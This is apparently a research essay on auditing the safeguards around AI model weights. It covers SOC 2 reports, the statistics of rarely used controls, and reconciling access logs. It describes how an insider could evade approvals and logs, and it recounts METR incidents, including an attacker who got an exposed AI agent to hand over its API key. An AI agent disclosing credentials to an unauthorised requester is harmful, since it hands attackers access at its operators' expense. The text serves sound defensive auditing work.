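*On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) drew this distinction for statistics in general. An enumerative study describes a definite set of things. For example, a buyer might sample a shipload of ore to decide what it is worth. An analytic study examines the process that produced the things, to guide future action, as when a farmer compares varieties of wheat before planting. Deming said that checking 100% of the items gives a complete answer to an enumerative problem, subject to the limitations of the method of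 checking, but is still inconclusive for an analytic problem.

A Type II opinion is mainly enumerative because it covers a stated period that has ended. But a customer who reads the report in September wants to know whether the company will protect the weights next year, which is an analytic question. Arguably, the opinion is also partly analytic. If the auditor concludes that the control operated effectively "throughout" the six months, a reader may take this to mean that a fifth request in April would also have needed two approvals, which the four records alone cannot show.

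Deming argued that, in analytic problems, results depend on the conditions of the test, and no statistical method can extend them to other conditions. He quoted a letter from a large airline claiming that nine aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover all the conditions the aircraft would meet later. After that, he required the engineers or other experts he worked with to specify the range of stress in advance, and explained that the results would be valid only within that range.

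He also gave an example where extrapolation was reasonable. Two years of tests on a railway carrying iron ore pellets found little relationship between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight per car. The engineers and accountants used this result for later years because their knowledge of the railway made them confident that the pattern would continue, which statistical theory could not have shown.

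An auditor can learn more from a few approvals by recording the conditions of each one. If the same two managers approved all four requests during office hours, from engineers they knew well, the results are weak evidence of how the control would work for an urgent request on a Sunday night when one manager is away. The auditor can also record the order of the approvals, which, as Deming pointed out, averages and similar summaries discard. If the written reasons for four approvals get shorter each time, the auditor should be more concerned than if all four were equally thorough, even though both sets count as four clean results.

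The customer could wait for more cases, but reaching a demanding limit would take a very long time. The table assumes that every approval is clean and that the company continues to make eight a year.

| Desired upper limit at 95% confidence | Clean approvals needed | Time at eight a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 59 | 7.4 years |
| 1% | 299 | 37 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 374 years |

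A limit of 1% is not too strict when a failure could let someone copy the model, but after 37 years the early approvals would come from a process that no longer existed.

### Zero declared incidents

Incidents require a different calculation because there is no fixed number of occasions on which one might occur. Statisticians often use the Poisson distribution for such counts, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average number in a period is m, the chance of none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when m is 3.0. Aronson gives the same result in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, where the 95% interval for an observation of zero runs from 0 to 3.

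The hypothetical company declared no incidents in six months. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with an average of up to about six incidents a year. A company that averages two a year has a 37% chance of having no incidents in six months, and one that averages four a year has a 14% chance.

All of this assumes that the company detects and declares every incident. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles to about 12 a year. A longer quiet period lowers the limit slowly. With perfect detection, a year without incidents reduces it to three a year. Showing that the company averages no more than one incident a decade would take 30 years without an incident.

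The count also doesn't show how well the company would respond to an incident. With no incidents, there are no responses to test, so n is zero and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever the value of p. The result would be the same whether the response team always failed or never failed.

### Adding earlier evidence

These limits leave out everything the auditor knew before testing. That seems wasteful, because a company with two years of careful approvals deserves more trust than one that began last month. Bayesian statistics lets the auditor use such knowledge. The auditor expresses an initial belief about the deviation rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the new results.

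*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the beta distribution to estimate the probability of an event that has not yet happened. Beta(a, b) carries roughly the same information as having seen a events in a + b earlier trials. After n more trials with no events, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), with an average of a/(a + b + n).

Suppose the hypothetical company approved 20 grants before the period, all properly. An auditor who initially treats all possible deviation rates as equally likely uses Beta(1, 1). Adding the 20 earlier approvals gives Beta(1, 21), and adding the four new ones gives Beta(1, 25). The estimated deviation rate is 1/26, or 3.8%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 11.3%. An auditor who thinks staff changes have made the old records less relevant might count each earlier approval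 as half a case. The estimate then rises to 6.3% and the 95% upper limit to 18%.

| Prior, before the four clean approvals | Estimated deviation rate afterwards | 95% limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): all rates equally likely | 17% | 45% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): another common "neutral" prior | 10% | 36% |
| Beta(1, 11): 20 earlier approvals at half weight | 6.3% | 18% |
| Beta(1, 21): 20 earlier approvals at full weight | 3.8% | 11% |
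| Beta(1, 99): strong belief in a rate near 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The same four approvals give limits from 2.9% to 45%, so the choice of prior affects the limit far more than the test does. In the last row, the limit was already 3.0% before the auditor read any of the approvals. Even if one of the four had been improper, the estimate with that prior would have risen only to 1.9%.

Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem with supposedly neutral priors. With ten trials and no events, the 95% upper limit can be anywhere from close to zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors the analyst chooses. They concluded that such an analysis is not objective, and that analysts should choose a prior that reflects what they actually know. This seems right for weight access too, provided the auditor states the prior and the evidence for it. Approvals from before the period can then inform the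 estimate of how reliable the process is, but they still generally cannot show that the control operated during the period.

They also warn against using an upper limit as a forecast. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for certain rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using a prior based on medical advice and knowledge of the test gave 5.3%. The upper limit looked cautious, but it made the disorder seem less likely. A security team could make the same mistake by assuming that its theft detector gives many false alarms and then dismissing the first real alarm.

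### Combining several kinds of evidence

Auditors can fairly answer all these calculations by pointing out that they rarely rely on one test. The AICPA's 1992 guide says that conclusions usually rest on evidence from several sources, and the PCAOB warns that risk levels used for sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit includes many interrelated tests. For weight access, the auditor could inspect the software that enforces two-person approval, interview the approvers, and compare the approvals with the list of people who have access.

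The weaker the sample, the more this other evidence must contribute. For tests of account balances, the PCAOB illustrates this by multiplying the chances that different safeguards and tests would each miss a problem. This method, applied loosely, gives a rough answer for the hypothetical company. If 10% of approvals were improper in the long run, four approvals would all look clean 66% of the time. To reduce the overall chance of missing the problem to 5%, the other evidence could miss it no more than 7.6% of the time (0.05/0.656). If 1% of approvals were improper, the limit would be 5.2%, so the four approvals would contribute almost nothing and the auditor's conclusion about the process would depend mostly on the other evidence.

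Multiplying the chances also assumes that the tests fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why this is often wrong. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions won't fail together. Experiments found that this helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent, partly because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others. Two-person approval has the same weakness. If each approver would accept 10% of improper requests, independence implies that both would accept only 1%, but the real rate may be higher because a convincing forged request may fool both.

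Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil aircraft. They showed that if an observer starts with no useful prior belief and sees a system run for some time without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for at least the same time again before failing. To claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. A prior belief can shorten the test, but if the test covers only a tiny fraction of the time claimed, the observer must believe nearly the whole claim before testing begins.

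They applied similar reasoning to a method that has succeeded every time so far. With a uniform prior to represent initial ignorance, the probability of success next time after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For four proper approvals this is 5/6, or 83%, matching the first row of the table of priors. The chance that all eight of next year's approvals will be proper is only 5/13, or 38%. In their analysis, combining a good development record with a long failure-free test raises confidence further, but not dramatically.

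The argument applies to the approval process because the evidence is so limited, even though the process is not expected to meet aviation standards and the company's auditor does not give an opinion on a failure rate per billion hours. Aircraft software can run for thousands of hours on a test bench, whereas the approval process operates eight times a year. Incident response is closer to another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when something else has already gone wrong. For both, the important measure is the probability of failure on demand, and a period without incidents includes no demands from which to estimate it.

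Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a software fault may introduce a new one, and that only a long period without failures can give confidence in the fix. If the hypothetical company replaces its approval software after finding a deviation, the new version may well be better, but the old version's clean approvals are weaker evidence about it.

### An adversary who chooses the moment

The upper-limit formula requires what O'Reilly's *Case Summary* calls Bernoulli trials, meaning independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Managers occasionally forgetting a signature may fit this description, but theft does not, because a thief can study the approval process and wait until one approver is on holiday or an outage makes everyone impatient.

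Suppose the company's control works on every honest request and fails on every deliberate attempt to deceive the approvers. If one request in 100 is such an attempt, the overall deviation rate is 1%. Four randomly arriving requests would include no deviations 96% of the time, and 25 would include none 78% of the time. The auditor's sample estimates the average deviation rate across all requests, nearly all of which are honest. Testing more honest requests would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how the control performs against deception.

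Littlewood and Strigini state a related condition for software: test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are representative of the inputs the program will receive. An attacker looks for unrepresentative inputs. The Poisson calculation has the same weakness, because the rate of attacks may jump when the company trains a more valuable model. If it does, six months with few or no attacks before the model exists would be a poor guide to the next six.

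The calculations for a fixed list of operations are more reliable here because they depend on the auditor choosing items at random, not on deviations occurring at random. If the thief's grant is one of the four on the list and the auditor tests two at random, the chance of including it is 50% however carefully the thief picked the date. This is a strong reason to prefer random selection to haphazard selection or a block of recent items, which an insider might be able to predict. Even if the test includes the grant, the auditor must still recognise a well-forged approval as improper.

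A thief may also be able to choose which list the theft appears on, or keep it off every list. An auditor who reads all four approvals will see any improper grant among them. But if the thief instead takes over the serving system's account and copies the weights in what looks like an ordinary read, the theft is one entry among 40,000, and a random sample of 25 has a 1 in 1,600 chance of including it.

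## How published reports treat controls that operated once or never

The hypothetical company's auditor has to record a result for every control, including an incident response procedure that nobody used. Published Type II reports show how other auditors have worded results for such controls and what evidence they accepted. But few companies publish their reports, and those that do are mostly small, so the sample is not representative.

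The fullest example is the report on minware, which analyses software engineers' productivity. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report* covers a software platform for designing materials, and ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a British hosting business. All three reports cover only the security category, and all three auditors' letters come from Tampa, Florida. None of the companies sells access to a large AI model.

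### Nine controls that did not operate

minware had a quiet year. Between 1 October 2024 and 30 September 2025 it hired one person, and no employee left. There are 79 controls in the test tables. For 70 of them the auditor, CBIZ CPAs, wrote "No exceptions noted". For the other nine it wrote "Control did not operate" and gave a reason.

This result is different from a deviation. If an employee left and nobody removed their access, the control failed. The control "did not operate" only if no employee left, so the auditor has to establish that none did.

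| Control at minware | What would trigger it | Evidence that nothing did |
|---|---|---|
| CC2.2.3: approve and announce changes to internal controls | A change to internal controls | List of internal control changes |
| CC2.3.1: get partners' agreement to new confidentiality terms | A material change to those terms | Question to the chief executive |
| CC2.3.2: tell outside users about control changes that affect them | A change of that kind | List of internal control changes |
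| CC4.2.1: report control failures to management and track repairs | A control failure | Tracking records showing no control changes |
| CC6.2.2: remove leavers' access | A departure | List of employees |
| CC6.5.2: wipe equipment before disposal | A disposal | Log of repurposed equipment |
| CC7.3.2: record, assess and follow up security issues | A reported security issue | List of security incidents |
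| CC9.2.3: follow up problems found in vendor reviews | A problem in a review | Reviews of a sample of critical vendors |
| CC9.2.4: confirm that former vendors have removed confidential data | The end of a vendor relationship | List of vendors |

In all nine cases, CBIZ also inspected a policy or other document to check what staff would have to do if the occasion arose, which provides evidence of the control's design. The evidence that the occasion never arose varies in quality.

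For example, CBIZ could identify departures by comparing employee lists from different dates, but it might miss a contractor who left. minware expects contractors as well as employees to follow its security policies. An AI company that gives contractors privileged weight access would need a list of everyone with that access, whoever employs them.

CC4.2.1 operates when a control fails. To show that it had not been triggered, CBIZ checked that nobody had changed the company's internal controls, but a control can fail without being changed. CBIZ found no exceptions in the 70 controls it tested, which makes an unreported failure less likely, but it did not give that as its reason. For CC9.2.3, CBIZ inspected reviews of only a sample of critical vendors, so it could not rule out a problem with another vendor.

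The incident control, CC7.3.2, is the most relevant to model weights and applies to "reported security issues". CBIZ marked it as not having operated because no security incidents had occurred. But someone has to assess an issue before it is classed as an incident. CBIZ inspected minware's most recent monitoring alerts when testing another control. If an employee had examined a suspicious alert and dismissed it as harmless, part of the incident-handling process would have operated. The alerts may all have concerned slow servers, in which case CBIZ's entry was right.

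The hypothetical company's auditor could test a sample of dismissed alerts, including any about unusual reads of the weights, to see whether staff investigated before deciding that nothing was wrong.

### Controls tested on one occasion

CBIZ tested four of minware's controls on what it called "the only new hire". The controls required the employee to acknowledge the handbook, sign a non-disclosure agreement, pass pre-employment screening and receive documented authorisation for system access. CBIZ noted no exceptions.

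For the first three controls, CBIZ examined the only new hire of the year. The test therefore covered every hire that year, but with one success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the long-run failure rate is still 95%. CBIZ wrote "the only new hire", so readers could see how little evidence there was.

The access control is less straightforward because it applies to all internal users, and existing employees can ask for more access at any time. CBIZ tested it only on the new employee's onboarding records. At the hypothetical company, all four grants of privileged weight access might go to engineers hired years ago, and an auditor who tested only new hires would miss them.

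CBIZ also inspected minware's annual review of user access. Such a review can reveal permissions that people should not have, but it could miss one granted in March and withdrawn in April. A week of improper access may be long enough to copy model weights.

To test the rotation of SSH keys, which staff use to log in to servers remotely, CBIZ inspected the policy, the settings and one recently completed rotation. This evidence shows what minware intended, how it had configured the system, and that a rotation had taken place. CBIZ did not state how many rotations there were during the year.

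The same control also requires minware to revoke compromised keys. CBIZ wrote that it had tested this, but the evidence it listed does not include a revocation, so there may have been no compromised key to revoke. It gave the whole control a single result, "No exceptions noted". If minware had listed revocation as a separate control, CBIZ might well have marked it "did not operate". The same problem applies to an AI company's root key, because a scheduled rotation is weak evidence of how staff would replace the key after a break-in.

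The control closest to emergency access in minware's report covers urgent software changes, which must go through the normal process afterwards. CBIZ inspected records for "a sample" of these changes but didn't give the sample size, although the report shows that it tested one new hire for another control.

The wording of a control can also decide its test result. minware's CC6.5.1 requires data disposal policies to be in place, which CBIZ could test by reading documents. CC6.5.2 requires staff to confirm that data is unreadable before they dispose of equipment, which CBIZ could not test without a disposal. Similarly, an AI company that had no requests for weight access in a year could receive "No exceptions noted" if its control said "our policy requires two people to approve weight access". If the control said "two people approve each grant", the accurate result would be "did not operate".

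Companies have some reason to prefer the first wording. Zeltser points out in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the examined company defines the system boundary, chooses its auditor and decides how its controls address each criterion. This gives it an incentive to favour controls that produce good evidence. A developer could also draw the boundary around its customer-facing service and leave out the servers where it trains and stores new models. Controls over the weights on those servers might then not appear in the test tables.

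### From test results to the opinion

CBIZ concluded that, in all material respects, "the controls stated in the description operated effectively" throughout the year. The opinion paragraph makes no exception for the nine controls that did not operate.

Just before the opinion, CBIZ included an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which draws attention to something without changing the opinion. In it, CBIZ referred to "certain controls that did not operate", directed readers to the test tables, and said it did not test the operating effectiveness of those controls under CC6.5, the criterion on disposing of equipment. CBIZ did not mention incident handling or leavers' access by name.

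CBIZ gave no reason for naming only CC6.5, but it probably did so because the opinion concerns whether minware's controls, taken together, met its commitments under the criteria. For most criteria with an untested control, another control had operated. Under CC6.2, for example, CBIZ could not test the removal of a departing employee's access, but it did test the authorisation of the new employee's access and the annual access review.

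CC6.5.1 complicates this explanation, because it belongs to CC6.5 and CBIZ tested it without exceptions. But CBIZ's evidence for it included only documents (a policy, a procedure and a checklist). CBIZ had a little more evidence for the other criteria. For CC4.2, whose own control did not operate, it could cite an annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. For CC2.3, it could cite a working contact page and an email notification from that page.

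On this reading, CBIZ named CC6.5 because it was the only criterion for which CBIZ had no evidence that staff or systems had done anything. This fits the test tables, but it is an inference. CBIZ may instead have followed a house convention or overlooked the other criteria. Management at minware was less precise, stating that "the controls designed to address" CC6.5 did not operate, although CBIZ reported a favourable test result for one of them.

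The AICPA's guide treats non-operation separately from failure. In the 2018 edition, according to the contents listed by World of Books, paragraph 3.156 has its own heading, "Considering Controls That Did Not Need to Operate During the Period", and the next heading is about deviations. The reporting chapter also covers controls that did not operate, in paragraphs 4.86 to 4.88, directly before two paragraphs on emphasis of matter. This order fits CBIZ's use of an emphasis-of-matter paragraph, but does not show why it named only one criterion.

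The current guide, from 2022, lists factors for periodic controls. They are useful for a key rotation that took place just before the period, but less useful for incident response, which may have no earlier operation to consider.

For CC7.4, the criterion on responding to incidents, minware relied on the same three controls as for CC7.3: a written response plan, the incident-handling control that did not operate, and an annual tabletop exercise. The hypothetical company could probably get the same favourable opinion with no incidents if it had a plan and held an exercise. Without an exercise, it would have only documents to show, and the auditor should name CC7.4 in an emphasis paragraph, by the same reasoning that seems to explain the treatment of CC6.5.

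The other two reports show that auditors can also give a favourable opinion when some controls fail.

| | minware | QuesTek | ANS Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 | August 2024 to July 2025 |
| Auditor's letter | 1 December 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 13 October 2025 |
| Exceptions | None; nine controls did not operate | Yes, with management's responses | Yes, with management's responses |
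| Emphasis paragraph | Yes, naming CC6.5 | No | No |
| Opinion on operation | Effective in all material respects | Effective in all material respects | Effective in all material respects |

Insight Assurance, which audited QuesTek, and ANS Group's auditor both found exceptions, but neither qualified its opinion. They must have judged that the controls as a whole still gave reasonable assurance despite the exceptions. Their letters mention management's responses to the exceptions but don't identify the controls involved. The letter about minware gives more detail about a control that had no occasion to operate than the other two letters give about the controls with exceptions.

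A customer therefore cannot learn from a favourable opinion whether two people approved every grant of access to model weights. The customer has to find that control in the test tables and see whether the auditor recorded no exceptions, an exception, or that the control did not operate during the period.

### Statements by management

In eight of the nine cases at minware, CBIZ concluded from records it inspected that nothing had happened. In the ninth, which concerned changes to confidentiality terms, it inspected an agreement template and then asked the chief executive whether there had been any changes. The company is small, so the chief executive may well have known, but CBIZ didn't mention checking the answer against a list of contracts.

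CBIZ's report also shows why such questions need careful wording. CBIZ asked the chief executive to confirm that no non-disclosure agreements had recently been "executed" and that confidentiality terms had not changed, yet it had inspected an agreement signed by the new employee. The two are consistent if the question covered only business partners, as the control does. A dated list of agreements with partners would have removed the doubt.

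SOC 2 requires management to make a written assertion, which is more formal than an answer in an interview. The older SAS 70 reports did not require one, and Zeltser says the change made companies formally accountable for the report's claims. Managers who have to sign may check their facts more carefully, but the signature adds no independent evidence, and even honest managers can vouch only for incidents they know about.

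Management at minware signed a statement that nothing had happened that would require the CC6.5 controls to operate. CBIZ also inspected the log of repurposed equipment. The log makes the evidence stronger than the signed statement alone, because an auditor can compare it with other records, such as purchases or an inventory. But the log also came from minware, and its value depends on whether staff recorded every disposal.

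How much assurance an auditor gives on a management statement also depends on where it appears in the report. ANS Group's system description has a heading for incidents since the last review. Management writes the description, but the auditor gives an opinion on whether it meets the AICPA's description criteria. QuesTek's responses to exceptions are in a separate section at the end, and its auditor, Insight Assurance, expressly gave no opinion on that section. If an AI company used such a section to say it had since corrected an improper grant of access to model weights, readers would have only the company's word for it.

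Even if the hypothetical company's managers sign a statement that there were no incidents in the six months, the auditor should inspect the incident list and describe that inspection in the test tables. Otherwise, customers cannot tell whether "did not operate" means that an auditor searched the records or that a manager said nothing had happened.

### Templated reports and "no exceptions noted"

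Readers of a Type II report usually have to trust that the auditor designed and carried out the tests properly. In 2026 the AICPA warned that auditors do not always do so. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a Journal of Accountancy article by the AICPA's technical director for peer review, describes SOC 2 examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. If an auditor has not designed an examination around the client's own risks, peer reviewers should class it as "nonconforming", meaning it did not follow professional standards in all material respects.

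In peer review, other accountants check a firm's work. *Journal of Accountancy* notes that reviewers often can't detect a template by reading one SOC 2 file, because its use shows only when files are compared. When reviewers see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may select about five examinations from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 examinations as a risk factor. AICPA staff planned to start contacting peer review teams early in their work from 1 June.

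Many firms base their sample sizes on the same AICPA guide, so identical sizes are not suspicious by themselves. They are a problem when the risks differ. Testing two of four access approvals may be reasonable for a staff calendar, but it would be hard to defend for model weights.

The AICPA is concerned partly about software that collects evidence for SOC 2 examinations. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reports that dozens of vendors now offer such software, and that some promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to networks of accounting firms. A director at Schellman described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. The article also warns that auditors in rushed examinations may rely too heavily on inquiry and take the client's word.

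Most of the critics quoted by Journal of Accountancy work for accounting firms that compete with the high-volume providers, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They also acknowledge that the software can help auditors collect evidence directly from a client's systems, and vendors argue that it makes SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Automatic collection could improve the testing of rarely used controls, because an auditor who can retrieve every change in weight permissions needs to rely less on a manager's memory of the four approvals.

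More seriously, a whistleblower investigation described in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* alleged that Delve, a compliance software start-up, had produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of these claims. The article says such practices are unlikely to be the norm, but recommends that customers be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents.

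If a company declares an incident once every five years on average, a Poisson model gives it an 82% chance of a year without one, so the "did not operate" result at minware is unremarkable. If 100 companies had the same rate and their incidents were independent, the chance that none of them would declare one in a year would be about two in a billion. A year without any declared incidents would therefore mean that their true rate was far lower or that many of them were failing to notice or report incidents, but a customer could not detect this pattern from one report.

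A customer can at least look for signs that the auditor adapted the tests to the company. One sign is CBIZ's reference to "the only new hire", which would be wrong for most other clients. An error in minware's report shows why readers should check the test as well as the result. One control prohibits the use of confidential data in test systems without prior authorisation. CBIZ wrote that it had inspected the test databases to verify that such data "was utilized", and noted no exceptions. As printed, the test contradicts the control, probably because CBIZ left out the word "not".

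The meaning of "No exceptions noted" therefore depends on the test listed beside it. In minware's report, CBIZ used the phrase for a policy it had read, a single hire, one recent key rotation and samples of unstated size. For the hypothetical company's approvals, an informative entry would state that there were four grants in the period, that the auditor inspected all four, and that two authorised people had approved each one before access began.

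The AICPA may have a chance to encourage such entries. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that draft revised criteria are open for comment until 15 January 2027. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports a separate proposal on how companies describe their systems. A requirement to state how many times each event-driven control operated would take companies little effort and let customers distinguish four tested approvals from one or none.

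## Whether the access log and incident list are complete

The auditor's count of four grants of weight access at the hypothetical company is reliable only if the list of grants is complete. If an engineer received access in March without an approval ticket, that grant is missing from the list and the auditor cannot select it for testing. If the four listed grants were all properly approved, the auditor would calculate a deviation rate of 0%, but the true rate would be one in five, or 20%.

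Random omissions matter less for controls that operate often. If the log of 40,000 automated reads lacked 100 entries at random, a sample of the rest would estimate the failure rate almost as well. But a thief's deletions would not be random. Omissions matter most for the incident list, which has no entries. If an incident was left off the list, the auditor cannot report that the response procedure did not operate.

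Auditors call the access log and incident list "information produced by the entity" (IPE), a term for any list, log or report that the examined company supplies and the auditor relies on. The company has an interest in what its lists contain, and an employee can export the wrong one by mistake.

### Checking a list against its source

The PCAOB requires auditors of US public companies to test the accuracy and completeness of this information, or the controls over its accuracy and completeness (Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, 2024). The standard for SOC 2 examinations has a similar heading, "Evaluating the Reliability of the Entity's Information", according to O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*.

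The AICPA has proposed bringing AT-C 205 closer to its rules for financial audits. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* indicates that the proposal would require evidence about accuracy and completeness in examinations but not in reviews, which give less assurance.

Auditors sometimes misunderstand these tests. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which covered seven large UK firms, found that some teams did not realise that IPE testing concerns the reliability of the information, not the amounts in the accounts. A SOC 2 auditor would make a similar mistake by treating a close reading of four approval tickets as evidence that access was granted only four times.

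CBIZ lists four checks on IPE in minware's report and says it performs a combination of them where possible. The hypothetical company's auditor could apply all four to the list of approvals.

The auditor first checks where the records came from. An export from the ticketing system is better evidence than a spreadsheet that a manager updates by hand, and it is better still if the auditor watches an employee run it. The source must also cover the whole examination period. If a system keeps entries for only 90 days and the company exports them on 30 June, nearly all the entries from January to March will be missing.

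Next, the auditor inspects the query, script or settings that produced the list. A search for tickets marked "approved" would leave out requests the company granted without approval, which are the failures the auditor is looking for. The query might also cover only one of two storage locations, or use the wrong time zone and miss several hours at one end of the period.

The auditor then checks the list against the ticketing system by comparing totals and tracing individual entries. Tracing from the list to the system shows that the four tickets are real, and tracing from the system to the list shows whether the export left any out.

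Finally, the auditor looks for gaps in sequence or timing. If tickets for weight access have their own numbering and run 101, 102, 104 and 105, someone should explain what happened to 103, which may have been a request that the engineer withdrew. If they share numbering with other requests, such as those for new laptops, gaps are normal and this check shows little.

Looking for unusual gaps between entries works well for finding missing automated reads but poorly for finding missing approvals. The serving system reads the weights about once every six and a half minutes, so a gap of six hours would mean about 55 missing reads if the pace is steady. A single deleted read would be harder to spot, because it would only widen one interval from about six and a half minutes to thirteen. Approvals arrive about once every six and a half weeks. If they arrive at random, there is a 63% chance of seeing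 none in any given three weeks, so nobody would notice a missing one from the dates alone.

CBIZ does not state in the test tables which of the four checks it applied to each list. For lists that management uses in a control, such as the list of accounts in an access review, CBIZ also inspects how management satisfied itself that the list was valid and complete. This step is useful because, at the hypothetical company, a manager who reviews everyone in the "weights" group could easily miss an administrator whose wider permissions include access to the weights.

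### Matching the approvals with other records

A grant that never had a ticket is missing from both the ticketing system and the export, so the two will agree perfectly. To find it, the auditor needs records that other systems create whether or not anyone asks for approval. Suppose the hypothetical company keeps these four:

- identity records, which list each change to an account's permissions;
- storage logs, which list each read or copy of the encrypted weight files;
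- key-management logs, which list each use of the keys that unlock the weights;
- emergency-access records, which list each use of the break-glass procedure and the review that followed.

The auditor has to compare the tickets with the records of grants and reads in both directions. Starting from a ticket, the auditor checks that the right person received the approved access after both approvals and lost it on time. Starting from the other records, the auditor checks that every grant of access to a person and every read by a person has a ticket. Only this second direction can reveal a missing ticket. The FRC gives an equivalent from accounting, where the auditor checks that supplier invoices appear in the report of what the company owes.

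| Compared with the tickets | Mismatch when starting from a ticket | Mismatch when starting from the other record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Access began before the second approval, went to the wrong account or never ended | Someone received permission without a ticket |
| Storage logs | The engineer read more files than the ticket allowed | A person read the weights without a ticket |
| Key-management logs | The engineer read the files but there is no matching use of a key | Someone used a key with no matching read, perhaps to open an encrypted copy held elsewhere |
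| Emergency-access records | Someone wrote a ticket afterwards to cover an emergency | Someone used emergency access and nobody reviewed it |

Suppose the auditor finds six grants of permission in the identity records but only four tickets. One grant without a ticket went to the emergency account during an outage in February, and the emergency-access records contain the reason and a later review. The other came from a script that restored an engineer's old permissions when the company moved to a new server, and nobody approved it. The approval control should therefore have operated five times, for every grant except the emergency one, but it failed once. The auditor would then search the storage logs to see whether the engineer opened the weights.

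Many mismatches will have innocent explanations. An engineer may never use the access that two managers approved. A server may unlock a key once and use it for several reads, leaving different numbers of entries in the two logs. Clocks on different systems may differ by a few minutes. The auditor therefore has to match entries by person, file and approximate time, then check the company's explanation of each unmatched entry against another record.

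A computer can run the same comparison on all 40,000 automated reads. Each should have come from a known serving machine that was loading the model at that moment. If 39,999 of them match the company's deployment records, the auditor should investigate the remaining one by hand.

The FRC illustrates IPE testing with a sample of 15 items. A sample that size may be enough to judge whether a report is generally reliable, but it would almost certainly miss one suspicious read among 40,000.

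### Access that leaves no mismatch

Even if all four records agree, someone may have copied the weights. The storage logs cover only the places where the company knows it keeps the weights. A researcher might have saved a version of the model on a training cluster, or an engineer with approval might have made an unencrypted copy to investigate a fault. Once that copy is on another machine, reading it doesn't require the company's keys, and copying it again creates no entry in any of the records.

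Organisations do lose track of where sensitive material is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described a database that was supposed to contain results only from less sensitive models but accidentally included some output from sensitive ones. In May 2026 a bug in a public website made the database's unpublished contents accessible in principle. METR learned of the bug from an independent security researcher, and believes that attackers probing its systems at the time did not find it. METR had earlier taken the faulty service offline as a precaution against those attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

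The serving machines hold usable weights in memory while they answer customers, so an intruder who controls one could copy the weights from there. The storage logs would also miss this copying, because they would contain only the ordinary read that loaded the model.

If one administrator can grant access, read the weights and delete entries from all four records, agreement among the records is very weak evidence that they are complete. The company can reduce this risk by sending each entry immediately to a separate account where the administrators of the weights cannot change it. The auditor should then find out who could edit the entries or turn off logging, including anyone who had that power for only part of the six months. A cloud provider's own records may also help, because the company's staff cannot rewrite them.

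Reconciliation also can't show why someone used their access. If two managers approve an engineer's access for one day in May and the engineer makes an extra copy to sell, the records of the ticket, permission, read and key use may all match. They may also match if a thief uses the engineer's stolen login. The auditor would then find a complete population and a control that operated as designed.

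### Incidents that nobody has noticed yet

To check whether an empty incident list is complete, an auditor has to start from the places where an incident might first have been noticed, such as monitoring alerts, help-desk tickets, unexpected bills and messages from security researchers. The list itself has no entries to trace back to a source. For each serious report, the company should have either an entry on the incident list or a record of why it decided nothing had happened.

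Some of these reports come from outside the company. minware makes its customers responsible for telling it immediately about suspected breaches, including compromised accounts, and expects Amazon Web Services to report security incidents on the infrastructure minware rents. The hypothetical company's auditor could ask to see the reports it received from customers and suppliers. If a customer complained in April and the incident list was still empty in June, the company should explain why.

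These checks do not help if nobody noticed the incident. Three cases from 2026 show how long discovery can take, though none reportedly involved stolen model weights.

METR says an attacker stole one of its API keys in March. An API key is a credential that lets software send requests to an AI company's models. A researcher had put the key on a personal server that ran AI agents. The researcher had also used AI-generated code to build an app on the server, which was supposed to require a Google login. Because of a flaw, the app silently stopped checking logins and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its key and added a login key of their own to get back in later.

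The attacker used the stolen API key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. The key worked only for publicly available models, and the developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR gave several reasons for missing such heavy use. Its staff often ran large evaluations and were used to spurious error messages. Not all users of its usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit. There was also no bill to attract attention, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since expanded its logging, worked to remove needless alerts and added spending alerts where possible.

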